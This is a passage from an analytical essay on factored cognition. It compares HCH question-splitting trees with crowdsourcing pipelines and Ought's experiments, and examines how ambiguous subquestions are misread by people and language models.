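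But crowd researchers wanted to go well beyond the usual case. In *Crowdsourcing General Computation*, Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues proposed research on general problem solving by crowds, with decomposition and the routing of subproblems among its central ideas. That aim is close to the aim of factored cognition, so an HCH tree should be compared with the systems that crowd researchers built for complex work.

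### Who splits the task

The Carnegie Mellon group presented one such system, CrowdForge, in 2011, with three kinds of step. In a partition step, a worker splits the task, for example by writing an outline for an article. In a map step, for each part of the outline, several workers each do a small task, such as finding one fact. In a reduce step, a worker combines the results, for example by turning the facts into a paragraph. The names come from MapReduce, a method of spreading a calculation over many computers. The requester doesn't need to know the subtasks beforehand, because the software creates them from the worker's outline.

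The group used CrowdForge to produce five short articles about New York City. On average, an article took 36 small tasks, cost $3.26 and ran to 658 words. Eight other workers each wrote a whole article alone for $3.05, averaging 393 words. Fifteen other workers rated each article on five-point scales. The Simple English Wikipedia article on New York scored 3.95, the group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones averaged 3.75. With so few articles, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the group and individual averages about one time in twenty.

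In another test, workers helped a hypothetical family choose a car. One worker listed criteria, such as safety, and another listed cars. The software made a table from the two lists, and other workers found facts for each cell and condensed them into a sentence. This took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. The researchers couldn't get anyone to make such a table alone, even when they offered more than they had paid the whole crowd.

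These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to split up work, but they are weaker evidence for HCH than they look. One person could compare six cars in an afternoon, but workers on Mechanical Turk weren't willing to, and splitting the job got around that. HCH is supposed to get around a limit on ability, by answering questions that its one person couldn't answer in the time available even if they tried hard. A fair test would compare the crowd with a single motivated person, and CrowdForge's individual writers, who produced 393 words for three dollars, probably weren't motivated.

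CrowdForge blurs the distinction that Ought drew, since its workers split the task in the partition step. But they could do so only where the designer had provided for it. CrowdForge didn't support recursion, so a worker asked to find a fact about the city's history couldn't decide to split that question again. Turkomatic, a system from 2012, went further and let workers split the tasks themselves. Requesters on Mechanical Turk have mostly chosen to do the splitting, but Turkomatic shows that they don't have to.

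In one of the New York articles, a single worker wrote a bad outline, and the later work based on it suffered. The Carnegie Mellon group tested a remedy in a separate experiment on outlines for an article about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Twenty workers each wrote an outline, and another twenty each combined three of these into a new one without adding anything of their own. When other workers compared an original outline with a merged one, they chose the merged one 61 per cent of the time. Merging also removed the worst outlines. A person in an HCH tree could do the same by asking several copies how to split an important question, then asking another copy to combine their suggestions.

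On the hardest task, the designers did most of the splitting themselves rather than leaving it to the workers. The task was to turn a *Science* paper on how social influence affects the popularity of songs into a newspaper article. Two professional journalists helped the designers work out what such an article needs, and the designers tried several ways of obtaining each part. At first they gave workers the whole paper and asked for the most important point, which proved too much for them. Workers did better when they saw only the abstract, along with an abstract and opening paragraph from another story as a model. The final design had 31 kinds of subtask, used 262 contributions from workers and cost about $100.

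Four people with relevant expertise, including the journalist and the paper's first author, rated the results out of seven. The opening paragraphs scored between 1.25 and 6.25, and the descriptions of the research between 1.8 and 4.4. None of them mentioned an important finding of the paper, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The paper's author remarked that many real reporters had missed it too. The crowd needed a lot of help to do this well, and people did most of the hard thinking about how to split the job outside the pipeline. An HCH tree can't call on journalists who already know what form the answer should take, so its copies would have to work out the split by themselves.

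### What each worker can see

Editing is hard to split among workers because every sentence depends on its neighbours. Kittur (2015) asks readers to imagine giving their next paper to a hundred workers and telling them to improve anything they find. The workers would duplicate each other's efforts and disagree, and none of them would know the whole paper. Kittur uses this example to introduce a later version of a 2010 paper on Soylent, a Microsoft Word add-in that lets writers send text to Mechanical Turk.

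Bernstein and colleagues, who built Soylent, divided tasks such as shortening a paragraph into three stages that they called Find-Fix-Verify.

1. Find: about ten workers each mark at least one passage that could be shorter. The software keeps the passages that at least a fifth of them marked.
2. Fix: three to five workers rewrite each of these passages. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the sentences that contain the passage.
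3. Verify: three to five new workers vote against rewrites that are badly written or change the meaning.

One pass reduced five test documents to between 78 and 90 per cent of their original length and cost an average of $1.41 per paragraph. A seven-paragraph document involved 264 workers. For a typical paragraph, workers took 18.5 minutes to accept the tasks and about two minutes to do them.

Some of the errors came from the way Soylent divided the text. In one technical document, a sentence listed two parts of a key, each with a description followed by a name in brackets. Two workers shortened the halves separately, and the halves no longer matched because one worker cut the name and the other cut the description. Each edit was sensible, but neither worker could have known what the other would do. The same thing could happen to two copies in an HCH tree, who would see less than Soylent's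 workers, who had at least read the whole paragraph.

Crowd researchers have usually responded to such problems by showing workers more of the overall work. Mobi, a system for planning trips, lets every participant see the current plan, because the plan as a whole has to meet the traveller's requirements and someone who sees only one activity can't tell whether it does. The CrowdForge paper suggests that workers should sometimes see each other's contributions, but warns that reading them takes time and can lead everyone to take the same approach.

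The Knowledge Accelerator, a system from 2016, is closer to an HCH tree because its designers tried to avoid depending on one person to keep track of the whole project. Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016) reports that the work may be too complex for such a person to follow, and that the project may slow down or collapse if they leave. In the prototype, each worker handled a small piece of information, and the system made new assignments from what they found. HCH also has no overall coordinator, but a copy makes the next assignment instead of software.

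Ought isolates the workers in its tree much more than Soylent or Mobi isolate theirs, to keep the record complete. This isolation is hard to enforce in an open market. Vaughan reports that studies found crowd workers belong to a rich communication network rather than working in isolation. Two workers on the same tree might well discuss their work in a forum, which would probably improve their answers but leave gaps in the record. Anyone who needs real isolation would do better to recruit people under an agreement not to discuss the work, though this would probably cost more.

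### Whether one worker can stand in for another

In HCH every node is the same person, who wants the question answered, whereas crowd workers want to get paid. This difference in motive is one of the main problems for designers of crowd systems.

Bernstein and colleagues worked with more than 10,000 workers during the project and concluded that about 30 per cent of the results of open-ended tasks are poor. Some workers do as little as possible. One, asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes, corrected a single misspelt word. Others do too much. One, asked to reword a phrase, replaced "dominant" with a string of ten synonyms, which made the sentence ungrammatical.

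At that rate a deep tree would be unreliable, since mistakes accumulate from node to node. Checking helps to some extent. Of 126 suggestions for shortening text, 37 were ungrammatical. Workers in the Verify stage rejected 19 of those, but also 15 that were fine. In a separate proofreading test, 28 of 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical. The system found 33 of the 49 errors in the texts, and workers fixed 29 of them by choosing the best suggestion for each passage. Choosing the best of several answers seems more reliable than weeding out every bad one, and a parent in a tree could do it by asking a subquestion several times.

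A more powerful method for simple labels estimates how accurate each worker is. Vaughan traces it to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. Suppose many workers have judged whether each website in a set contains profanity. The method first gives each site the label that most workers chose. It then treats these labels as correct and estimates how often each worker is right. It uses those estimates to find the most likely label for each site, then repeats the last two steps.

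The effect can be large. Suppose Ann is right 95 per cent of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60 per cent of the time. Ann says a site contains profanity and the others say it doesn't. A majority vote would go against Ann, but her answer favours profanity by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, while the others' answers each favour the opposite by only 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If the three make their mistakes independently and both labels are equally common, the odds that Ann is right are 19 / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 8.4 to 1.

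This method rarely suits a tree, because it requires each worker to label many items and several workers to label each item from the same short list. A subquestion in a tree typically comes up once, and its answer is a sentence or two. Repeating a question would help even less in a tree of exact copies. Three copies of Hugh who see the same page make the same mistake, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. The mistakes of different people are more likely to cancel out, which gives a crowd one advantage over the ideal. But a crowd also departs further from the definition, because the answer at the root no longer reflects any one person's judgment.

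### What the work is for

A crowdsourcing customer wants the finished product, such as an article about New York. Ought wants an answer too, but it cares more about the record of how people reached it, because a model can learn from that record. This leads Ought to work in ways that would make no sense in a crowdsourcing pipeline.

In its 2018 talk, Ought gave the example of deciding whether two sentences contradict each other. A requester on Mechanical Turk would ask a worker. But a model that learned only to copy such judgments could not handle a language that none of the workers knew. Ought therefore considered splitting the question until it depended very little on anyone's grasp of the language. One might start by working out a sentence's meaning from the meanings of all pairs of phrases within it. Counting any run of neighbouring words as a phrase, a sentence of twenty words contains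 210 phrases and 21,945 pairs. At three cents a pair, one sentence would cost about $658.

These figures didn't trouble Ought, because it expected models to learn to replace the large trees, whereas a crowd pipeline has to pay for every step. This is the biggest difference between the two, but it concerns what happens to the answers afterwards, so the people doing the work might not notice it. The table compares Ought's tree with the two crowd systems whose results are described above.

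| | Soylent | CrowdForge | Ought's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task | The designer sets three stages; workers pick the passages | The designer sets the stages; a worker writes the outline | Any worker may split their own question |
| What a worker sees | The whole paragraph | The material for one step | One workspace |
| Depth | Three stages | Three stages, or more if the designer nests them | As deep as the budget allows |
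| Why people do the work | Pay | Pay | Pay or interest, though the ideal assumes a wish to help |
| Whether workers are interchangeable | Mostly, but nobody votes on their own rewrites | Mostly | Yes, by design |
| What the output is for | A shorter or corrected text | An article or a table | An answer, and a record to train models on |

In practice, a tree of paid workers is a crowdsourcing pipeline with stricter isolation and no fixed depth. Both differences make the work harder, so a tree should have at least the problems that crowd researchers ran into.

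### Ought's relay trial

From September to November 2018, Ought tested a simple version of factored cognition, using a chain rather than a tree, on programming problems from Project Euler. This website sets mathematical puzzles for programmers and checks the answers automatically. A simple example is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought estimated that one of its players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

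The first player saw the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of this work, took over the document and the editor. This continued until a player's program produced the right answer.

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. They solved four problems in 48 hours of combined work. This amounted to 288 turns, or an average of 72 minutes per problem started, which is within the range that Ought gave for one person working alone. But the turns were spread unevenly, and many problems got too few to have a realistic chance of being solved.

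Some relays went well. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and found the answer. On another, A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts ended with an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers and made substantial progress. One line of their program wrongly set a value to "False", and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. By then there was so much to read that nobody could easily find it in ten minutes.

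One participant later described sometimes spending an entire ten-minute turn reading a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. The participant got the most done when an earlier player had left a task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players also developed conventions as they went along, using brackets and crossed-out text to show which notes others could skip. Some spent their turns tidying up the document and listing what to do next.

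Ought concluded from the trial only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working on Project Euler problems. It said "probably" because it hadn't made a rigorous comparison and thought players might improve as they developed strategies. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said there wasn't much to conclude about the larger question, because the poor results could have come from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software. He did conclude that the software should let people hide details from the next person, and that whoever hands over part of a problem should first decide what the answer to that part should look like.

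Unlike in HCH, every player in the trial also had to make sense of the original problem and all the notes before doing anything useful, which probably made the trial harder. In a tree, someone higher up would have read the problem and passed on a small piece of it. In 2019 Ought moved on to experiments with Mosaic, software for trees in which each person sees only one node, and said the relay would be less relevant if this kind of splitting turned out to be important. However, the 41-player chain suggests a problem for trees too, because a copy who receives only the output of faulty code is even less likely to find the fault than a player who can see the code.

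### Whether hard thinking can be split at all

John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes, who both write about AI alignment, doubt that better software or more practice would help. They argue that hard thinking doesn't divide up this way. Byrnes bases his doubts on how he thinks the brain works. He describes a person's understanding as many small routines running side by side, each mostly inactive until it detects a situation where it can contribute.

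His example is the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac. The rule isn't quite true, but a programmer can rely on it because they will notice when an exception comes up, without having to go through a list of exceptions first. If the code contains a file path, they remember that the two systems write paths differently. If it draws a window on the screen, they remember that this can cause trouble too.

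Byrnes contrasted factored cognition with a team meeting. In a meeting, someone can sit quietly until a colleague suggests an idea, then say that they tried it last week and it didn't work. In factored cognition, each person presents a report and leaves the room, so they aren't there to mention something important that the later discussion would have reminded them of. Byrnes called himself cautiously pessimistic for this reason, though he agreed that the problem might have a solution.

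The analogy fits what went wrong in Soylent. If the two workers who shortened the list had been in the same room, either could have pointed out that the halves no longer matched. Some designs in Ought's taxonomy would restore some of this contact, for example by reopening a workspace when one of its inputs changes. But these help only if someone already suspects a problem, or if a rule happens to send the right information to the right person, whereas in the meeting the person who knows about the failed idea realises without prompting that it matters.

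The people in a tree could try to make up for this by asking more questions. After every step in a program, they could ask one copy whether the step involves a file path, another whether it draws anything on the screen, and so on through every known exception. This would take a great deal of work, but Ought doesn't consider that a problem. Getting the list of exceptions is harder. A programmer has built theirs up over years without writing it down, and most of it would come to mind only when they saw the relevant code.

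Ought itself raised a similar difficulty. Someone who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved many simpler ones and picked up concepts and habits from them. In a tree of people who each have 15 minutes, nobody has that background. Stuhlmüller said it wasn't entirely clear to him how to replace this kind of learning. One might begin by translating the relevant parts of the textbook into explicit statements linked by pointers, so that later copies could ask whether one statement implies another.

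He acknowledged that this resembled "good old-fashioned AI", the older approach of writing down knowledge and rules of reasoning as symbols. Ought hoped to succeed where that approach had failed, mainly because it could accept exponentially growing amounts of computation. That advantage matters if earlier researchers failed for lack of computing power, but much less if they failed because people can't write down most of what they know.

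Defenders of the approach reply that small trials can't settle the matter. In an online discussion of Ought's work, one defender said he didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises without additional tricks, and doubted that Ought had either. Ought had talked early on about reaching larger trees by storing answers for reuse and automating some of the splitting. He added that Ought tended to choose tests whose success would support a case for safety, rather than tests whose failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work.

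The difference in scale is large, since the ten-level tree described earlier would take about 460 times as much work as all the relays together. But if failure at a small scale never counts against the hypothesis, then trials small enough to run provide evidence only when they succeed, and so far they have succeeded mostly on tasks that one willing person could do alone. A better test would give each person the same ten minutes and see whether groups of 40 and 160 solve more and harder problems than groups of 10. Steady improvement with group size would make it reasonable to expect more from larger trees, while no improvement would suggest that Byrnes is right. The relay trial can't provide this comparison because its players were spread over too many problems.

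### Models in place of the crowd

Since 2023, researchers have also rebuilt crowd pipelines with language models as the workers, which removes several of the differences between a pipeline and HCH. Low pay no longer leads to careless work, and there is no 18-minute wait for a worker to accept a task. A system can use the same model at every node, which makes the workers more alike than any crowd of people could be. It can also isolate them properly, because each call contains only what the system puts into it.

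These changes don't ensure that anyone splits the question well. The clearest measurement of how much this matters comes from a system in which people split the questions and a model answered them. Salimzadeh, Gadiraju and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Crowd-Powered Decomposition of Complex User Questions*, used a model that translates plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A user might ask, for example, for the total population and average area of all North American countries above a certain size. The leading models of the time answered more than 80 per cent of easy and medium questions correctly, but fewer than half of the complex ones.

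Salimzadeh and colleagues first had the model answer the complex questions whole, then had people split them into simpler questions for it.

| Who split the questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% |
| 83 crowd workers | 59% |
| Five SQL experts | 76% |
| The researchers, working back from the correct queries | 79% |

The crowd workers nearly doubled the model's accuracy even though they weren't SQL experts. This is better evidence for HCH than the car comparison, because the model had been failing for lack of ability, and splitting the questions helped it succeed. But the task was easier than it would be in a tree, because the model received the simpler questions in order, as a conversation, and could use the earlier ones to understand the later ones. It was also easier because each question had a correct answer in the database, so the researchers could tell a good split from a bad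 one.

Salimzadeh and colleagues wanted to use the crowd's work to train a model that would split questions automatically. H′ does this job in the 2018 training loop. So a crowdsourcing pipeline can also serve as the first stage of amplification, but the quality of its splits then limits what the model learns. With the same kind of model answering the questions, the experts' splits led to 17 more correct answers in every hundred than the crowd's did. Models that do their own splitting are also limited by the quality of their splits, which is why GPT-5.2 did much better on the mathematics problems mentioned earlier when it had hints about how to split them.

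## How an ambiguous question is read differently in different subtasks

Even a sensible split of a question goes wrong if whoever receives a subquestion takes it to mean something the asker didn't intend. Most questions in everyday language are ambiguous. If people are talking about jobs and someone asks which local employer is the largest, the others will think of the one with the most staff. In a conversation about tax, they might think of the one with the highest turnover. The word "largest" fits both, so listeners choose a meaning based on what they have just heard.

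A copy in an HCH tree interprets an ambiguous question using whatever is in their workspace. The parent knows what the subquestion is for, so its meaning seems obvious to them, but the child has to infer it from the little text they receive and from what people usually mean by such words.

A copy answering a subquestion may not notice that it is ambiguous. If they always think of a hospital's size in terms of beds, they may never realise that "largest" had another reading, so they have no reason to ask or to warn anyone. This differs from missing a fact such as the price of laser surgery, because the copy knows they don't know the price and looks it up or asks.

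### One question with eight readings

For example, Hugh might want to know what share of a city's 100,000 jobs are at its largest hospital, and so ask, "How many people work at the city's largest hospital?" "Largest" could refer to beds or to staff. "How many people" could mean a headcount or full-time equivalents, which count two half-time nurses as one person. "The city" could mean the area within the city limits or the whole metropolitan area. Each of these three terms has two readings, so the question has eight.

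| Hospital | Location | Beds | Headcount | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | City | 1,100 | 6,200 | 5,000 |
| Riverside | City | 850 | 7,400 | 5,900 |
| Lakeside | Suburb | 1,300 | 8,800 | 7,100 |

Hugh means the hospital with the most staff inside the city limits, and he wants a headcount because he will compare it with the number of jobs in the city. The right answer is 7,400, which is 7.4 per cent of those jobs. The eight readings lead to only six different answers, from 5,000 to 8,800, because Lakeside is the largest hospital in the metropolitan area by both beds and staff. A tree could arrive at a wrong answer in four ways.

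Copies working on different subtasks may read the same ambiguous phrase differently. Suppose Hugh asks one copy how many people work at Riverside and another how many people work in the city. The first copy finds a staffing report and returns 5,900, measured in full-time equivalents. The second finds a survey of jobs and returns 100,000, which counts every part-timer as one. Hugh divides the first number by the second and gets 5.9 per cent. Both copies correctly answered a reasonable reading of their question, but the percentage is meaningless because it mixes two units.

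A child may answer a different question from the one the parent meant. Hugh asks which hospital is the city's largest, and the child, taking "largest" to mean the most beds, replies "Northgate". All the later subtasks are then about Northgate. Even if the copies agree about who counts as an employee, Hugh still ends up with 6.2 per cent, the figure for Northgate.

A copy may answer without saying how it interpreted the question. If the copy who looked up Riverside had replied "5,900 full-time equivalents", Hugh could have asked for the headcount instead. From "5,900" alone, he can't tell that anything is wrong. If the system stores the reply for reuse, someone else who asks the same question for a different purpose will also receive the number without its unit.

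A quotation may change meaning when it is taken out of context. Suppose a copy finds the sentence "We employ 9,500 people" in Riverside's annual report and passes it up word for word. In the report, "we" referred to the company that owns Riverside and four clinics in other towns, but Hugh may think it means Riverside alone. He may well trust the figure more because it is a quotation.

These failures call for different checks. Comparing the two subtasks would show that they used different units, but not that everyone had been working on the wrong hospital. To find that out, someone has to compare the child's reading with what Hugh had in mind. To catch the misleading quotation, someone has to go back to the annual report.

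### Identical copies and different people

Exact copies of Hugh respond identically to the same page, so two of them can understand "largest" differently only if their pages differ in some other way. For example, one page might include a list of bed numbers and the other a summary of the payroll. Such disagreements are easy to trace because the record contains whatever caused them. But sending several copies the question alone won't reveal that it is unclear, because they will all read it the same way.

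Crowd workers may read the same text differently because they also differ as people. A former nurse may take a question to be about beds, while an accountant takes it to be about the payroll. These differences produce more mismatches within a tree.

Language models fall between the two. They usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can read the same text in two ways, but it often doesn't. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this with simple programming exercises whose descriptions had been altered to leave something open. On average, the programs a model wrote for an altered exercise were 2.79 times as inconsistent with each other as those it wrote for the original. But when a model wrote ten programs for each altered exercise, all ten behaved identically for 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of the exercises, depending on the model and the exercise set.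 A designer who relied on disagreement to find unclear questions would therefore have missed at least half of them.

### The chance that five subtasks agree

Suppose five subtasks depend on a term with two readings, and the person answering each subtask independently chooses the more common reading with probability 0.8. All five choose the more common reading with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.3277, and the less common one with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.0003, so they agree in about 33 per cent of cases. If the question contains three such terms, and the choices are independent from term to term, all five people agree on all three terms in 0.328³, or about 3.5 per cent, of cases.

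The chance of full agreement depends heavily on how dominant the commoner reading is.

| Chance that a subtask takes the commoner reading | All five agree on one term | All five agree on three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 3.5% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 21% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 46% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% |

Exact copies would agree more often than this, because they make similar choices when they see similar pages. Some mismatches would also be harmless, for example if Lakeside is the largest hospital by either measure. So 3.5 per cent is a pessimistic estimate of how often such a tree gives a usable answer. Even so, terms that would each cause little trouble in a single question can cause a lot in a tree.

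Subtasks can also agree on a reading and still misunderstand the question. If Hugh means the rarer reading, five subtasks that agree will nearly always agree on the wrong one, by odds of 0.8⁵ to 0.2⁵, or 1,024 to 1.

### Ought's trial with film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment on whether people who each saw only one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. Ought's staff had already split the arguments into steps for the participants, so the experiment tested whether small pieces of an argument still have enough meaning for someone to judge them.

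An expert on Ought's staff read a whole film review by the critic Roger Ebert. The expert then wrote a claim about it that they considered either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert also built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step of the case, but could do so only by quoting from the review.

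Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with supporting quotations and the rebuttals. At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, each with its own quotations and rebuttals. Different steps went to different judges, so some judged how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations, while others judged how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true.

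At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their judgments using two settings, a percentile and a threshold. For example, if four judges think a step is 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent likely to be valid, the 25th percentile of their judgments is 17.5. The step passes if the threshold is 15 and fails if it is 20. A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

Ought built 51 claim trees and had enough judgments to analyse 49 of them, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Judges made 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1, and 1,552 at depth 2, where the trees had a total of 207 steps. Without any evidence, the judges' median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly.

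Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. After collecting the data, it looked for the settings at each depth that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims that the method accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80 per cent.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72 | 30 | 1 |
| Threshold | 59 | 69 | 23 |
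| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, of which ten were true, and rejected 14 true ones. It was right about 34 of the 49, while rejecting every claim would have been right about 25. This is a real improvement if it holds up. But the depth 0 column shows how much the choice of settings can flatter a method. The judges there had nothing to go on, and the settings still produced perfect precision, by accepting only two claims. (The published counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, so they seem to include the two that the rest of the analysis leaves out.)

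Other settings gave much worse results at depth 2.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The best settings used the first percentile, which in effect means following the most sceptical judge on each step. With the median, which might have been a more natural choice when planning the trial, and a threshold of 75 per cent, the method would have done hardly better than rejecting everything. Ought acknowledged that combinations with both high precision and high accuracy were rare, and that its results didn't show whether depth 2 was significantly better than depth 1.

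The settings mattered so much because judges who read the same text disagreed widely about the same steps. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50 per cent even when the claim was false. Ought thought the disagreement meant that the task hadn't been clear enough, and suggested that it might be worth starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. That would probably reduce the disagreement, but partly because arithmetic can be read in fewer ways.

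### The "kids" and the "brats"

One of the false claims, simplified here, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described the film as being about "slumming brats". A judge who saw only these phrases could reasonably conclude that the characters were teenagers. The critic meant that they were immature people in their twenties, as was clear from other parts of the review, such as a mention that one of them had graduated from college.

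Ought described the general pattern with two probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review.

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Someone who sees only the quotation gives the claim odds of better than 3 to 2 in favour, and someone who sees the whole review gives it odds of worse than 1 to 9. The rest of the review therefore shifts the odds by a factor of more than 13.5. The judge can't allow for this, because nothing in the quotation suggests that the rest of the review would matter so much.

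The second expert knew what the review said but could hardly convey it, because rebuttals had to be quotations of no more than 200 characters. Ought found that 300 characters would sometimes have been enough, but in other cases the relevant remarks were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. One sentence in the expert's own words, such as "these characters are adults", would have settled the matter, and Ought proposed allowing such rebuttals in future.

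Surrounding text can also mislead. Another false claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. Three of the subclaims concerned the film's politics and its reception, and the fourth was that the critic was excited to see the film spread. In fact the critic was pleased that people could see its artistic treatment of history. Ought attributed the judges' mistake to a failure to notice missing evidence. But anyone who has just read three statements about politics will tend to assume that the excitement was political too.

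### How much ambiguity contributed

To study the errors in detail, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. By Ought's count, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. (The precision and accuracy given for these settings imply eight false claims accepted, not nine.) Many trees had several problems, so Ought listed them under more than one cause.

For false claims that passed, the most common causes were that judges overlooked missing evidence and that single steps were too complex, each affecting eight trees. Ambiguous or figurative evidence affected three trees, and in three the main claim wasn't clearly false. So ambiguity was, by Ought's count, a minor cause of the errors the organization most wanted to avoid.

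Ambiguity had more to do with the rejection of true claims. Eight of these 12 trees had at least one of three problems. Six relied on ambiguous or indirect evidence, in five it was unclear whether the main claim was true, and three contained an ambiguous or poorly defined claim. Indirect evidence differs somewhat from ambiguity, but cutting a text into quotations causes trouble with both. One critic conveyed a good opinion of a film through a whole paragraph describing its scenes, and no single sentence from it would have convinced a judge that the critic liked the film.

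Ought listed several weaknesses in the trial besides the choice of settings after the fact. The same staff member wrote each claim and the case for it, knew the experiment's purpose, and had been told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, so they may have known more than they were meant to, although Ought asked about this and excluded the judgments of those who said they did. Judges of main claims at depth 2 could see up to 400 characters of supporting text, twice the limit for judges at depth 1.

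Evans (2020) announced the trial on LessWrong, a discussion forum, in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, commented that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that Ought had talked about more experiments but didn't seem to have published further updates. His description of the results is fair. The trial's individual cases are more useful than its accuracy figures, since anyone can check how the word "kids" misled the judges.

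### Questions that models misread

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, measured how often models meet unclear questions in four standard collections of test questions, and what happens when they do. They used a model to pick out questions that have no single interpretation without further context. It flagged 15.9 per cent of a sample from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 53.4 per cent of FRAMES, where a question typically links several facts.

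These percentages are rough. The sorting model matched the existing labels on only 71 per cent of one test set and 77 per cent of a smaller, expert-checked one. Errors that frequent might alone account for the 15.9 per cent, though they are less likely to explain a figure above 50 per cent.

Huang and colleagues sort unclear questions into four types, which are a useful checklist for anyone about to send off a subquestion.

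- Something necessary is missing, as in "What's the capital?"
- A word or name could refer to different things. "The Giants" are both a football team and a baseball team.
- The perspective or level of detail is open. The First World War "broke out" at different moments politically and militarily.
- The standard is open, as in a request for the best smartwatches.

The hospital question contains at least two of these. "Largest" has no stated standard, and "the city" can cover two different areas.

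GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse on the unclear questions in all four collections. Huang and colleagues then had a model rewrite these questions to make them specific. Scores rose by 7.8 to 20.3 points in seven of the eight combinations of model and collection, and fell by 1.6 points in the other. For example, GPT-4o's score on the unclear questions in HotpotQA rose from 34.6 to 51.8. The rewriting model was given the correct answers, so these gains are the most one could expect. A parent in a tree doesn't know the answer when they write the question.

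Some answers counted as wrong may have been right under another reading. When asked "Who is the richest club in the championship?", GPT-4o named Leicester City, while the official answer was Manchester City. The Championship is also the name of the second tier of English football, where Leicester has played but Manchester City does not play today. A copy who answered "Leicester City" would not be able to detect any mistake.

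### When an early reading settles the later ones

A tree has a difficulty that single questions don't, because each answer becomes part of the next question. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is a test built around this problem. One of its questions is about the best-selling pickup sold by the company that makes the "Mustang". Most people think of the car, which leads to Ford and its pickup trucks. But Fender makes a guitar called the Mustang, and a pickup is also the part of an electric guitar that detects the strings' vibration.

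Suppose a copy is asked "What is the best-selling pickup from the maker of the Mustang?" and divides the question in two. The first child answers that Ford makes the Mustang, though Fender also makes a guitar by that name. The second child is then asked "What is Ford's best-selling pickup?" However carefully they check the wording, they won't find an ambiguity, because nothing in their question gives them a reason to think of guitar pickups.

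The test contains 2,209 multi-step questions. Each question has exactly two readings, and the two readings have different answers. Park and colleagues kept a question only if all four models they used classified it as ambiguous, and five people who checked a sample of 60 agreed with nearly all of those classifications. A system gets credit for each correct answer in its reply, so one that always answered one reading correctly and ignored the other would score 50.

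The best system scored 38.7. Park and colleagues designed it to list the possible readings of a question before it searches, and its score fell to 25.1 when they removed the step in which it writes out those readings as separate questions. ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching, scored between 21 and 23 with each of three models from 2025. Two graduate students who could search the web freely scored 73 on a sample of 60 questions.

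The systems did much better when ambiguity was the only difficulty. On ASQA, a collection of ambiguous one-step questions, ReAct averaged 82.3 by the same measure, and Park and colleagues' system averaged 91.2. The two collections differ in other ways, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that a model that handles ambiguous one-step questions well may not do so when the ambiguity is spread over several steps.

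The best system scored 46.5 on questions with an over-specific condition, but only 33.9 on questions where a name could refer to two different things. A question about the highest mountain in Europe is of the first kind, because the answer could be Mont Blanc or Mount Elbrus depending on where Europe ends. Park and colleagues think the scores differ because both readings of an over-specific condition tend to lead to much the same documents, while two things that share a name, such as a guitar and a car, lead to entirely different ones.

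In a sample of 2,085 questions that people had asked chatbots, Park and colleagues classed 61.7 per cent as ambiguous. The figure was 43 per cent for questions that needed several steps and 70 per cent for the rest, perhaps because people who ask complicated questions spell out more of what they mean. A copy with a few minutes to write several subquestions may not spell out as much.

### Agents that misread their instructions

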